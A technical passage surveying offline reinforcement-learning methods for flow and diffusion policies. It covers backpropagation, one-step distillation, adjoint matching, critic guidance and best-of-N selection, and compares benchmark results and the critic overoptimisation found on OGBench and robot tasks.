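Diffusion-QL, which Wang, Hunt and Zhou introduced in 2022, differentiates through the whole sampling procedure. Write flow(s,z) for the action that the policy produces from noise z. The flow version of the loss is

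L = α · (flow-matching loss on recorded actions) − average of Q(s, flow(s,z))

The method queries the critic only at finished actions, though these may be far from the data if α is small. Training has to store and differentiate through every sampling step, so it needs more memory and computation as the number of steps grows. *Q-Flow* reports that, with 50 steps, training took about twice as long as with its own method, which avoids storing and differentiating through every step.

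The larger problem is that backpropagation multiplies the gradient by a factor at each sampling step. In the obstacle example, where recorded drivers steered −1 or +1, a small change to a starting noise near zero moves the final action 11 times as far after four steps, which is why 0.01 ended at about 0.11. With ten steps, the combined factor is about 4,500. But for a starting noise of 0.5 and four steps, it is only about 0.001, because the sample ends close to +1 even if the early steps change slightly. The critic's gradient is therefore either greatly magnified or almost erased by the time it reaches the early steps, depending on the starting noise.

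#### A one-step estimate of the action

Efficient diffusion policy (EDP), from Kang and colleagues in 2023, avoids the long chain by guessing the final action from a partly noisy one. It mixes a recorded action with noise, as in ordinary flow matching, and extrapolates in a single step. Written for a flow, the loss is

L = α · (flow-matching loss) − average of Q(s, â), with â = xᵤ + (1 − u) v(s, xᵤ, u)

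The critic's gradient passes through only one evaluation of the policy network, however many steps the policy takes when it acts. But â averages all the actions xᵤ could still become. For the cloned policy in the obstacle example, the estimate is tanh(ux/(1−u)²). At u = 0.25 and x = 0.5 it is 0.22, close to the obstacle, although the finished action would be +1. At u = 0 it is zero for every starting noise. EDP therefore queries the critic between the clusters of recorded actions, even when the policy would never act there. The estimate is accurate near u = 1.

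#### Distillation into a one-step policy

Flow Q-learning (FQL) keeps a cloned flow and trains a separate network ω to turn noise into an action in a single evaluation:

L = average of α‖ω(s,z) − flow_μ(s,z)‖² − Q(s, ω(s,z))

The clone runs all its steps to produce the comparison action, but no gradient passes through them. The squared distance is an upper bound on the squared Wasserstein distance between the policy and the clone, so FQL limits how far actions move, even if they enter a region where μ has no data. Where the critic's slope is roughly constant, the loss shifts each cloned action by that slope divided by 2α. A steep false peak just off the data therefore pulls the policy strongly towards it. FQL evaluates the critic at the one-step policy's actions for both the gradient and the targets.

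A one-step network is also less expressive than a full flow. In the obstacle example, the ideal flow jumps from −1 to +1 as the noise crosses zero, but a smooth one-step network has to pass through the actions in between. *Q-Flow* illustrates the trade-off between expressiveness and stability on two-dimensional spiral data. When the cloning term was strong, backpropagation through all the steps reproduced the spirals and FQL did not. Weakening the term made backpropagation unstable, while FQL was comparatively stable.

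#### Gradients at noisy actions

Q-score matching (QSM) and diffusion actor-critic (DAC) take the critic's gradient at the noisy action itself. A diffusion network f usually learns to predict the noise ε in a noisy action x. DAC shifts that target:

L = average of ‖ f(s,x) − ( ε − τ∇Q(s,x) ) ‖²

QSM's original loss lacks ε and trains f to match −τ∇Q(s,x), so it does not keep the policy near the data. Li and Levine found that this version hardly learned anything offline, and added a cloning loss. Both methods take little compute, since each policy update needs one noisy action and one critic gradient, with no sampling chain.

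The critic is trained only on finished actions. Halfway between noise and data, the noise component of a forty-number chunk has a length of about 3.2, usually enough to move the chunk well away from the thin surface where recorded chunks lie. *Q-Flow* tested the ordinary critic on such intermediate actions by using its gradients in place of those from a value function trained for them. This worked well enough on some tasks but was unreliable on others, including the medium humanoid maze and ball dribbling.

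Even a critic that is right everywhere would give the wrong gradient at a noisy action x. The correct gradient is that of log(average of exp(τQ)), where the average is over the finished actions that x could still become. In the Gaussian example this equals τu/((1−u)² + u²), while the shortcut uses τ at every u. At u = 0.1 the shortcut's gradient is about eight times too large. Li and Levine also tested guided policies, which add the critic's gradient to the clone's velocity. These averaged 30 over the 50 tasks with the ordinary critic, and 35 and 37 with critics trained on noisy actions.

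### How adjoint matching works

Q-learning with adjoint matching (QAM), which Li and Levine introduced in January 2026, evaluates the critic only at finished actions and still avoids differentiating through the policy's sampling chain. It adapts a technique that Domingo-Enrich and colleagues developed for fine-tuning generative models. The technique treats sampling as a control problem, in which the velocity field steers a noisy path toward a good action and is penalised for departing from the clone's velocity.

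During training, QAM samples actions along the same kind of random path as TRQAM, which leaves the clone's distribution of actions unchanged:

dx = ( 2v − x/u ) du + σ dB, with σ² = 2(1 − u)/u

where dB is fresh Gaussian noise. The control objective is to maximise

average of [ τQ(s,a) − ∫ u/(1−u) · ‖v − v_μ‖² du ]

over paths that end in action a. The integral is the path divergence from the previous section, so this is the usual trade-off between the critic and a KL penalty, applied to whole paths.

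#### Why the optimum is the tilted policy

The reasoning from the first section also applies to paths. For a given starting noise z, the best distribution over paths is the clone's distribution with each path's probability multiplied by exp(τQ(s,a)) and divided by a constant Z(z) so that the probabilities add up to one. Z(z) is the average of exp(τQ(s,a)) over the actions the clone generates from z.

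If the path were deterministic, each starting noise z would lead to a single action, and Z(z) would equal exp(τQ) for that action. The two would cancel, leaving no reweighting. The noise schedule above prevents this by adding so much noise early on that the finished action is independent of z. Z is then the same for every z, and finished actions follow exactly the distribution μ·exp(τQ)/Z.

#### Carrying the gradient back through the clone

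Solving the control problem by ordinary backpropagation would again require differentiating through a long chain of steps. At each time u, it would compute an adjoint, the gradient of the remaining cost with respect to the current position x. The recursion for this adjoint runs backward through the velocity field being trained. If that field becomes steep, the steepness compounds over the steps and destabilises the next update.

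The lean adjoint g omits the terms that are zero at the optimum. What remains depends only on the cloned field v_μ:

dg = −∇ₓ( 2v_μ − x/u ) g du, starting from g = −τ∇Q(s,a) at u = 1

Each policy update then has four steps:

1. Sample a random path with the current policy, using ten steps.
2. Compute the critic's gradient at the finished action and multiply it by −τ.
3. Carry this vector backward along the path through the clone, one step at a time.
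4. Train v at each point of the path to minimise ‖2(v − v_μ)/σ + σg‖².

The last step is an ordinary regression whose target is v_μ − g(1−u)/u. No gradient flows through g or the path. Li and Levine extend the proof of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues to show that the only stationary point of this loss is the velocity field of the tilted policy.

The Gaussian example can be solved by hand. With μ = Normal(0,1), Q(a) = a and m = (1−u)² + u², the clone's velocity is (2u−1)x/m. The critic's gradient is 1 everywhere, and the lean adjoint works out as −τu/m. The regression target is therefore

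v = (2u−1)x/m + τ(1−u)/m

Following this velocity takes starting noise z to the action z + τ, so the policy is Normal(τ,1), as the formula requires.

It is also the policy that overoptimised earlier once τ passed 2. Adjoint matching removes error from the policy update but not from the critic. A more exact optimiser may even do worse if the inexact one was accidentally stopping short of actions whose value the critic overestimates.

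QAM still needs a backward pass through the clone at every step, and it is somewhat fragile numerically. The clone can also be steep, as it is near zero in the obstacle example. Li and Levine clip the gradients but acknowledge that a badly behaved critic can still destabilise training.

### When the best action is outside the data

The tilted policy never leaves the support of μ. If the recorded steering commands all lie between −0.5 and 0.5 and the best command is 0.6, no value of τ will let the policy reach it. Actions that are possible but very rare under μ are also difficult for QAM.

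The edit variant, QAM-E, adds a small network that changes each component of QAM's action by at most a fixed amount. The network is trained to raise the critic's score, with a bonus for randomness that keeps it from always making the largest edit allowed. The critic's targets also use the edited actions. BCQ, the earliest method above for keeping actions close to the data, used a similar network to adjust its samples.

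When the action is a chunk, a limit on each component still allows a larger change to the chunk as a whole. Changing all forty numbers by 0.1 moves the chunk a distance of 0.63, and the critic's value estimate may rise in directions that lead off the surface where the recorded chunks lie. Another variant replaces the edit network with an FQL-style one-step policy that stays close to QAM's actions instead of the clone's.

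### Fifty tasks and a strong Gaussian baseline

Li and Levine tested all of these methods except EDP and advantage conditioning on 50 OGBench tasks, with 12 random seeds and a million training steps. Every method had ten critics, and the manipulation policies produced chunks of five actions. These are the average success rates, in percent:

| Method | Where the policy update uses the critic's gradient | Average |
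|---|---|---|
| QAM with edits | finished and edited actions | 46 |
| QAM with a one-step policy | finished and one-step actions | 45 |
| QAM | finished actions | 44 |
| ReBRAC (Gaussian) | the policy's action | 40 |
| QSM with cloning | noisy actions | 39 |
| FQL | one-step actions | 36 |
| DAC | noisy actions | 36 |
| Backpropagation, control objective | finished actions | 35 |
| Plain backpropagation | finished actions | 11 |
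| Advantage weighting | nowhere | 8 |

QAM and advantage weighting have the same ideal solution, apart from the weight cap, but their average scores differ by 36 points. A guarantee about the optimum is therefore weak evidence of how close a method will get to it with finite data.

Most of the gap between QAM and plain backpropagation comes from QAM's control objective, not from backpropagation itself. Applying backpropagation to that objective raises the average from 11 to 35, and the lean adjoint adds the last nine points. The figure of 11 depends on the training set-up. On the large AntMaze tasks, plain backpropagation scored 2 in this comparison but 60 in the older set-up that *Q-Flow* also reports. Li and Levine conclude that backpropagation may be less of a handicap than earlier work suggested, though it is sensitive to implementation details.

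ReBRAC penalises distance from recorded actions in both the policy's loss and the critic's targets. It has the simplest policy in the table but beat every generative method outside the QAM family, although its one-point lead over QSM is too small to mean much. It did best in the ant mazes, scoring 57 in the giant one, where QSM scored 24 and QAM 18. The order reversed on the manipulation tasks. With two cubes, ReBRAC scored 9 and QAM 64. The recorded behaviour in these tasks is more complex, and chunking makes it even harder to model.

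This is evidence against assuming that the benefits of an expressive policy always outweigh its drawbacks. It does not isolate the effect of expressiveness, though, because ReBRAC's penalty in the critic's targets may account for much of its success in long mazes. A fairer test would give a flow policy the same penalty.

The gain from edits came almost entirely from the larger button puzzle, where QAM scored 0 and QAM-E scored 39. Without that puzzle, edits lowered the average from about 49 to 46. The tuned settings explain this. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching*, which lists the best values from Li and Levine's search, reports that QAM-E used τ = 0.1 on this puzzle and allowed edits of up to 0.9, in an action range from −1 to 1. So the flow barely followed the critic, while the edit network could move each action almost half the width of the range. The edit network looks more like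 a second policy with a very loose constraint than a small correction to a tilted policy. It worked on this puzzle, which had an unusually large dataset of 100 million transitions.

#### Sensitivity to τ

Li and Levine reran QAM-E with τ at 0.1, 0.3, 3 and 10 times its tuned value. τ mattered more than any other setting they varied, and using more than ten flow steps did not help. The best τ for plain QAM ranged from 1 on some cube tasks to 30 on the larger button puzzle. FQL's α ranged from 1 to 300.

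Li and Levine chose these values by running policies in the simulator on two of the five tasks in each environment, with separate seeds. They kept the number of tuning runs similar across methods, so the comparison between methods is reasonably fair. The absolute scores are still higher than someone with only the dataset should expect. A user who chose τ = 30 for a cube task would be following the critic thirty times as strongly as the best setting does.

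### Learning values for unfinished actions

*Q-Flow* returns to noisy actions but trains a second value function for them. Because a flow is deterministic, an intermediate point xᵤ leads to exactly one finished action under the current policy. *Q-Flow* defines the value of xᵤ as the critic's score for that action. Training takes a recorded action, mixes it with noise to get xᵤ, runs the policy forward to a finished action â, and fits

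V(s, xᵤ, u) ≈ Q̄(s, â)

The policy then learns the usual flow-matching direction plus a push up the slope of V:

v ≈ (a − x₀) + (1/λ) ∇V(s, xᵤ, u)

A smaller λ follows the critic more closely. The forward run needs no gradients, so training takes about as long per step as FQL.

If V were exact, its gradient would equal the gradient backpropagated from the finished action to xᵤ, including the enormous factors that arise near zero in the obstacle example. The benefit presumably comes from the learned network, which smooths out such jumps, and from updating each step of the flow separately. An ablation supports the second explanation, since training the policy by backpropagation through the sampling steps did worse even with the same V.

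*Q-Flow* lacks QAM's guarantee. In the Gaussian example it converges to a tilted policy, Normal(1.57/λ, 1), but there is no general proof. The critic still scores the policy's finished actions, so any overestimate of those actions carries over into V at every earlier step.

In FQL's original test set-up, *Q-Flow* averaged 54.4 and FQL 43.8. In Li and Levine's set-up, it averaged 47.5, QAM-E 44.8 and QAM 43.1. (The last two are slightly below Li and Levine's own figures because *Q-Flow* averages the last three evaluations.) The improvement is uneven:

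| Environment | ReBRAC | QAM | QAM-E | *Q-Flow* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant AntMaze | 54 | 15 | 1 | 41 |
| Medium humanoid maze | 67 | 64 | 56 | 85 |
| Two cubes | 9 | 64 | 65 | 38 |
| Large button puzzle | 0 | 0 | 36 | 0 |

*Q-Flow* attributes its weak results on the last two to chunking, which enlarges the noisy space in which V must be accurate. This is plausible, but *Q-Flow* matched the best methods on other tasks with chunks of the same length, including the smaller button puzzle.

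*Reversal Q-Learning* (Oberai, Park and Levine, 2026) also learns a value for unfinished actions, but treats every flow step as a separate decision. The dataset does not record these steps, so the method runs the current flow backward from each recorded action to find a path that would have produced it. An expectile then favours the better outcomes along these paths. Because the paths end at recorded actions, the value function's targets, like those in IQL, never require the critic's score for a new action. The policy update can still move an unfinished action to a point that the value function overrates.

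Treating ten flow steps as ten decisions would normally make the bootstrapping chain ten times longer. Oberai and colleagues avoid this by assigning every point on a flow path the value at the path's end, which introduces no bias because the rest of the path is deterministic. Their method scored 39 in the large humanoid maze, where QAM scored 11, and 37 in the giant AntMaze, where QAM scored 18 and ReBRAC 57. It scored only 23 on the task with two cubes. The results use four seeds and two million training steps, twice as many steps as Li and Levine used, so part of the gain may come from longer training. The strength of the cloning term was again the most important setting.

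### Whether the policy update is still the bottleneck

Park and colleagues argued in 2024 that policy extraction often limits offline reinforcement learning more than the critic does. They also found that when IQL agents continued training online, the policy's error often fell only in the states it visited itself and stayed flat in states from the dataset. This suggests that many offline policies were already about as good as they would get in familiar states but failed in unfamiliar ones, a problem that neither a better policy update nor a better critic for the recorded states would fix.

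*Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (October 2026) provides newer evidence on the other side. Its method, SQAM, replaces the backward pass through the clone with a crude formula, −u∇Q(s,a). In the Gaussian example, the correct adjoint has size τu/m, where m lies between 0.5 and 1, so with τ = 1 the formula is off by at most a factor of two. In real policies, the crude and correct adjoints point in broadly similar directions, but less so in manipulation than in the mazes.

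On its own, the crude gradient did poorly on the harder cube tasks. SQAM therefore adds a penalty to the critic's loss:

c · ( Q(s, policy's action) − Q(s, recorded action) )

This penalty resembles conservative Q-learning, but it lowers the critic's value only at the action where the policy update takes its gradient. It raised success sharply with three and four cubes. Penalising the size of the critic's gradient at the policy's action also helped, most clearly with four cubes. Neither an IQL-style critic nor ReBRAC's penalty on distance in the critic's targets helped much.

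SQAM averaged 75 over 50 tasks, compared with 68 for TRQAM and 35 for QAM. TRQAM is Dong and colleagues' version of adjoint matching, which holds the policy to a KL budget. SQAM uses the same kind of budget by default, so the critic penalty alone cannot explain most of its advantage over QAM. The 75 cannot be compared with the 46 in Li and Levine's table, because three of the ten environments used datasets of a different size from theirs. On a real two-armed robot, offline training with SQAM raised the number of successes from 26 to 41 in 90 attempts across three tasks. The training data included 30 episodes per task from the robot's own cloned policy, so it contained some of that policy's mistakes.

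SQAM's results suggest that the critic may now limit performance more than the policy update does. This need not contradict the 2024 findings. Weighted cloning leaves much of a critic's information unused, so a better update produces large gains. Once an update follows the gradient closely, the critic's errors at the policy's own actions matter more, and a penalty that lowers its values there becomes worthwhile. However, the same penalty helped the exact adjoint less than the crude one, so the critic's errors and the choice of policy update are not independent problems.

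The penalty can also reduce offline performance, as a large c did with two cubes. SQAM therefore turns the penalty off for that task, where it scored 58 and TRQAM scored 81. The choice between c = 0 and c = 0.3 was made by testing policies in the simulator.

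## Guiding or selecting actions at sampling time

One can train a flow or diffusion policy by imitation alone, freeze it, and use the critic only when the agent acts. One can use the critic to choose among several finished actions, or use its gradient to steer an action while the policy is still generating it. Either way, the user can change how strongly the agent follows the critic without retraining. Errors in the critic don't alter the frozen policy, but they still influence which action the agent takes.

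### Choosing among a clone's samples

In 2019, BCQ chose the highest-valued of ten sampled actions. EMaQ and SfBC later also selected among samples from a behaviour model. All three methods used samples to train the critic as well. *IDQL* (Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2023) separated critic training from sampling. Its implicit Q-learning (IQL) critic ranks samples from a diffusion model. Both learn from the same recorded actions, but neither affects the other's training.

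They arrived at this design by asking which policy an IQL critic corresponds to. IQL's state value V is an expectile of the recorded actions' scores, and they prove that it is also the average score under an "implicit" policy. This policy reweights the behaviour policy μ by κ for actions that score above V and by 1 − κ for those that score below. In the earlier example of a common action with a score of 1 and a rare one with a score of 2, V was 1.5 at κ = 0.9. The weights make the two actions equally likely, so their average score is also 1.5.

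Resampling the diffusion model's actions according to these weights reproduces the implicit policy, even if it has several peaks. But Hansen-Estruch and colleagues found that taking the highest-scoring of N samples (best-of-N) usually worked better. This makes the agent greedier than the policy whose value the critic estimates. In the example, the implicit policy takes the better action half the time, while best-of-N takes it 65% of the time at N = 10 and 99.9% at N = 64.

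Selection cannot improve on the best action in the sample. If 1% of the cloned policy's actions are good, a set of 16 samples will include a good one about 15% of the time. The critic's gradient can move an action toward higher scores even when none of the samples are good.

### Steering the flow with the critic's gradient

Q-guided flow, the method that Zhou and colleagues introduced in June 2026, changes only the sampling loop of a cloned flow. From a noisy action x at time u, each of the K steps does the following:

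1. Estimate the finished action in one jump, â = x + (1 − u) v(s, x, u).
2. Compute the critic's gradient there, g = ∇Q(s, â).
3. Add it to the clone's velocity with weight w, and take the step x ← x + (v + w·g)/K.

In the obstacle example, where recorded drivers steered −1 or +1, an unguided sample that started at 0.5 ended at +1. If the critic assigns higher values to actions further left, with Q(a) = −a, then guidance with w = 1 and four steps moves the sample through 0.5, 0.125, −0.148, −0.468 and −1.25. Guidance has moved the sample to the other cluster, and the clone's velocity has pulled it most of the way onto that cluster. The remaining error of 0.25 comes from the last step, which always ends at â + (w/K)·g, an ordinary gradient step away from the clone's estimate that no later step corrects. Using more flow steps reduces this error.

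Guidance doesn't remove the critic's errors either. In the Gaussian example, where μ is Normal(0,1) and the critic has learned Q(a) = a, Q-guided flow with many steps produces Normal(1.25w, 1). This is the tilted policy again, and its true value falls once w exceeds 1.6.

Q-guided flow takes two shortcuts. First, it replaces the derivative of â with respect to x with 1, whereas the exact gradient with respect to x would multiply g by that derivative. The derivative varies as much as the factors in backpropagation through the flow. In the obstacle example at u = 0.75, it is 12 when x = 0 and about 0.0003 when x = 0.5. Second, the method takes the critic's gradient at a one-step estimate of the final action instead of running the flow to the end. Zhou and colleagues also tried the full run, but it did worse, and they suggest that it commits each noisy point to one cluster too early. However,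 as in efficient diffusion policy (EDP), the one-step estimate often lies between clusters early in the flow.

They compared sampling-time methods on 20 OGBench tasks with 100 million transitions per dataset and chunks of five actions. Every method used the same kind of IQL critic. These are the average success rates, in percent:

| Method | Where it takes the critic's gradient | Average |
|---|---|---|
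| Q-guided flow | one-step estimate | 52.9 |
| Q-guided flow with the exact derivative | one-step estimate | 48.4 |
| QFQL | noisy action | 43.8 |
| Backpropagation through the flow | finished action | 38.9 |
| Gradient steps after sampling | finished action | 11.8 |

EDP, which trains its policy, averaged 51.1, and adjoint matching averaged 40.7. In all four environments, the τ chosen for adjoint matching was the lowest one tried, so adjoint matching might have done better with a lower τ.

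#### Higher scores and lower success

QFQL takes the critic's gradient at the noisy action. Its actions received higher critic scores than those of any other method, including best-of-N, which Zhou and colleagues treated as the reference for a strong optimiser. However, its success rate was nine points below that of Q-guided flow.

Across 256 states from the 20 tasks, QFQL produced the actions farthest of any gradient method's from both best-of-N's choices and their own nearest neighbours in the dataset. This is a clear case of overoptimisation. Neither QFQL nor best-of-N trains the policy on the critic, so the gap between their actions must come from how each one searches for high scores.

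Raising the guidance weight improved success in most environments until the weight became too large. Cutting the critic's training data to a half or a quarter lowered success on some tasks, while cutting the clone's made little difference. A frozen clone can also benefit from a critic trained alongside a different policy. Replacing the IQL critic with one trained on an adjoint-matching policy's own actions raised the success of Q-guided flow above that of the adjoint-matching policy.

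### How much freezing the policy contributes

In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue that offline methods should not train the policy on the critic at all. They expect the policy and critic to reinforce each other's errors because there is no new data to correct the critic.

Their first experiment trained three diffusion policies from the same initial weights on the ball-dribbling task. One only cloned the data, one weighted the recorded actions by their advantage, and one followed the critic's gradient with a cloning term. The researchers sampled actions from a cloned policy, projected them onto two dimensions, and marked the region that held 95% of them. The share of each policy's actions that fell outside this region was 6.8% for cloning, 31.3% for advantage weighting and 16.8% for the critic's gradient. Actions outside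 the region tended to have higher critic scores.

The critic moved both policies away from the behaviour-cloned policy, but the experiment doesn't show that these moves were mistakes, because a policy that rightly prefers a rare good action also lands outside the region. Advantage weighting drifted almost twice as far as gradient following. Exploitation of the critic's errors at unseen actions can't easily explain this, because advantage weighting imitates only recorded actions.

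The second experiment varied the coefficient α of conservative Q-learning on the task with two cubes. The policy stayed closest to the clone at α = 2 but succeeded most often at α = 10, so tuning α for closeness to the data would have picked the wrong value. Above 10, success fell and the policy did not stay any closer to the clone. Lin and colleagues suggest that a heavy penalty shrinks the differences in value between actions until the critic can hardly rank them.

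#### Thirty tasks with reranking

Their main comparison covers 30 OGBench tasks in which the agent receives a goal. With an IQL critic, replacing the critic-trained flow policy with a frozen clone and best-of-N raised average success from 47.89% to 68.49%. The gain was uneven:

| Environment | Policy trained on the critic | Clone with best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| Large AntMaze | 31 | 34 |
| Medium humanoid maze | 19 | 50 |
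| Ball dribbling | 78 | 93 |
| Two cubes | 67 | 79 |
| Scene with drawer and buttons | 64 | 71 |
| Button puzzle | 28 | 84 |

The button puzzle alone accounts for almost half of the total improvement. With a critic designed for long routes, the average rose only from about 51 to 57. A plain Q-learning critic, which has no protection against unseen actions, averaged a respectable score of about 62 when it ranked the clone's samples, but it did worse than the IQL critic in four of the six environments.

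Lin and colleagues chose N separately for each task, from 1 to 32, by average success over the five training seeds. This procedure requires a simulator and favours values of N that did well by chance. With the IQL critic, the best N was 1 on four tasks, all in mazes, which means no selection at all. On one of these tasks, this policy scored 11 and the plain behaviour-cloned policy scored 24, although the two should behave identically. Small differences between the methods may therefore be noise.

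An ablation on the button puzzle separates the effect of selection from the effect of freezing. These are success rates, in percent:

| Policy | N = 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the critic | 32.0 | 63.6 | 71.6 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 66.2 |
| Frozen clone | 0.0 | 32.0 | 64.4 | 75.6 | 78.2 | 76.4 |

Adding selection to the critic-trained policy more than doubled its success. Freezing the policy helped only when N was at least 8, and the two best scores, 78.2 and 71.6, differ by less than the larger of their standard deviations, 10.6. The result is much stronger evidence for drawing several samples than for keeping the critic out of policy training.

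More samples did not always help. With two cubes and the IQL critic, the success rate rose from 5% at N = 1 to 69% at N = 2 and 77% at N = 4, then fell to 62% at N = 32. Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to rare bad actions that the critic overrates. If 1% of the clone's actions are like this, at least one appears among the candidates in 4% of decisions at N = 4 and in 28% at N = 32.

### A collapse at four samples

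Kim, Jun and colleagues reported a much sharper failure in *Adjoint Guidance Flow* (September 2026). They worked with vision-language-action models, large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into chunks of robot actions. For each task, they trained ten critics on recorded runs of the frozen model. They scored each chunk as the critics' mean estimate minus half the standard deviation, so the score was already somewhat pessimistic.

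Their own method guides the flow without using the critics at deployment. During training, it runs the guided flow to a finished action chunk, computes the critic's gradient there, and propagates it back through the frozen flow, much as adjoint matching does. It trains a small network to predict the resulting direction at each noisy point. When the robot acts, the method adds this network's output to the flow's velocity.

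They also tried best-of-N with the same critics on MolmoAct2, a model with 5.5 billion parameters. The tests used four suites of simulated manipulation tasks under five visual conditions. The apparent advantage in the last column is the critic's score for the selected chunk minus its average score for all the candidates.

| Suite | No selection | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | Apparent advantage at N = 4, 8, 16 |
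|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 75.4 | 10.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.224, 0.344, 0.446 |
| Object | 83.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.218, 0.309, 0.359 |
| Spatial | 75.8 | 5.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.253, 0.363, 0.438 |
| Long tasks | 65.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.105, 0.137, 0.166 |

Gradient guidance with the same critics did not collapse. On the Goal suite, Q-guided flow scored 76.0 and Adjoint Guidance Flow scored 76.4. Kim and colleagues checked that best-of-N loaded the right critics, ranked candidates in the right direction and drew them independently, and concluded that it had overoptimised. They argue that picking the highest-valued candidate favours improbable action chunks whose value the critic overestimates, while guidance makes small corrections near the model's usual actions, where the critic has data.

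The rising apparent advantage is weak evidence for this, because the highest score tends to rise with the number of candidates under any critic, even a perfect one. For normally distributed scores, the expected advantage is 1.38 times as large with 8 candidates as with 4, and 1.72 times as large with 16. On the Spatial suite, the corresponding factors were 1.43 and 1.73. The fall in success is the evidence of a problem, and its size at N = 4 needs explaining.

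### How far four samples can move a policy

Let F(a) be the share of the clone's actions that score no higher than a. Best-of-N selects a when one of the N samples is a and the rest score no higher, so its density is

N · F(a)^(N−1) · μ(a)

Since F(a) is at most 1, selection multiplies the density of any action by at most N. The KL divergence from the clone is the average of log(N·F^(N−1)) over selected actions. F is then the largest of N uniform random numbers, whose logarithm averages −1/N, so

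KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N sampling from the original policy, log N − (N − 1)/N, gives 0.64 nats at N = 4, 1.20 at N = 8 and 1.84 at N = 16. Earlier work on language models treated this formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is in general only an upper bound. For example, if a model has just two equally likely outputs, the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large N is. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound by a method that also covers continuous outputs such as robot actions.

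By this measure, picking the best of four samples is a mild intervention. Dong and colleagues gave their trained policies KL budgets of 0.5 to 4 nats and improved on cloning. In the Gaussian example, picking the best of four raises the true value from −0.25 to 0.64, and picking the best of 16 raises it to 0.91. Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation curves for best-of-N in language models, and these also start to fall only at much larger N.

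#### Whether rare bad chunks could cause the collapse

In the clean condition, without visual changes, MolmoAct2 succeeded 97.2% of the time and best-of-4 succeeded 8.2% of the time. If a single chunk decided each episode and the critic always picked the worst of the four candidates, the robot would still succeed in at least 0.972⁴, or 89%, of episodes, because all four candidates would work at least that often.

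Dividing the episode into T chunks does not lower this floor if each chunk has an independent probability p of ruining the task. The clone then succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T, and the worst possible selector succeeds with probability (1 − p)^(4T), which is again 0.972⁴.

Improbable chunks therefore cannot be the main cause at N = 4 if each does damage independently of the others. Selection can raise a type of chunk from 1% of the clone's output to at most 4%. If one such chunk were enough to make a 20-chunk task fail, the clone itself would fail 18% of the time, not 3%.

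#### How small preferences add up

Damage can instead accumulate over successive chunks. Suppose each chunk moves the robot's hand off to one side by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the task fails if the total offset after 20 chunks exceeds 9.8 in either direction. Random errors partly cancel, so the clone succeeds 97% of the time. Now suppose the robot chooses each chunk from four samples, and the critic always gives the highest score to the one that goes furthest right. Each selected chunk then adds 1.03 on average, for a total of about 20.6, and the robot succeeds less than once in a thousand attempts.

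No individual chunk in this example is unusual, since about 15% of the clone's own chunks go further right than the average selected one. The KL bound applies to each decision separately and adds up to 12.7 nats over 20 decisions, so the robot can still reach a state where the clone performs badly. The bound also compares the policy with the clone only in the current state, so it doesn't show whether the robot has reached such a state.

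Accumulation is not enough without misranking. If the scores were unrelated to the chunks, selection would be a random draw, and the robot would behave exactly like the clone. Lin and colleagues confirmed this with two cubes, where choosing at random among 32 samples gave 6.7% success and plain cloning gave 7.2%. The critic has to prefer the same kind of mistake repeatedly, although the preference can be as trivial as a slight lean to one side.

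The harm from a biased critic also depends on how well the clone recovers. If the clone halved the accumulated offset with every chunk, and the tolerance were tightened so that it still succeeded 97% of the time without selection, the same critic would reduce success to about 72%. A drop to 8% suggests that MolmoAct2 recovers poorly from the states that selection leads it into, or that the critic's preference is more harmful than a bias toward one side.

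Kim and colleagues validated their critics on simulated runs. Successful runs received higher values than failed ones, and the values rose as a task progressed. This tests whether a critic can distinguish good situations from bad ones, but best-of-N requires it to compare action chunks in the same situation, and the training runs show the outcome of only one chunk at each point. A critic can predict success well from the camera images alone and still rank chunks arbitrarily.

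A model that nearly always succeeds also provides few failures to learn this comparison from, but that can't be the whole explanation. SmolVLA, a smaller model, succeeded 89.6% of the time on its Object suite, and this rose to only 90.6% using best-of-N with critics trained in the same way.

#### Why guidance survived

Following the critic's gradient with Adjoint Guidance Flow raised MolmoAct2's success by 1.1 points over the four suites, a small but statistically significant gain. The critic's gradient may therefore be useful near a typical chunk, even if its ranking of widely separated chunks is not. This fits the part of Kim and colleagues' explanation that concerns small corrections. KL divergence does not distinguish small changes from large ones, because it ignores how far apart two chunks are.

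The comparison was also somewhat unequal. The researchers chose each guidance strength by its success rate. For Q-guided flow, the range included weak settings, and they chose the weakest on two of the four suites, whereas the smallest setting they tried for best-of-N was N = 4. A one-point gain is also compatible with guidance that hardly changed the robot's behaviour. Testing N = 2, a random choice among the four candidates, and the lowest-scoring candidate would help to separate these explanations. If the lowest-scoring candidate did better than the highest-scoring one, the critic's ranking would be at fault.

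Guidance had a larger effect on a real robot arm, in two tasks with 75 paired attempts per method. The unguided model succeeded in 66.7% of attempts, Q-guided flow in 68.0% and Adjoint Guidance Flow in 84.0%. Both guided methods used the guidance strength that had worked best in simulation, with no further tuning on the robot. Q-guided flow had been more sensitive to this setting in simulation, so the gap between them may be due as much to the transferred strength as to the quality of the gradient. Replacing the critics with a small network saved 20 milliseconds per chunk, which is small compared with the roughly 640 milliseconds the model takes to generate one.

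### Why sixteen samples helped elsewhere

In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, best-of-N kept improving from N = 4 to N = 16. Q-guided flow did better than best-of-4 and about as well as best-of-16, with far less computation. The best of four guided samples matched the best of 16 unguided ones.

These results are compatible with the collapse if the critics differ in how well they rank chunks within a state. Suppose that the true values of the clone's chunks and the critic's scores are jointly normal, with correlation c. Selection then changes the true value by c × 1.03 standard deviations at N = 4 and by c × 1.77 at N = 16. More samples therefore always help if c is positive, even with a very noisy critic, but if c is negative, selection hurts even at small N and does more harm as N grows. If the correlation is positive for ordinary chunks but no longer holds among the highest-scoring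 ones, success rises and then falls as N grows, as it did for Lin and colleagues with two cubes.

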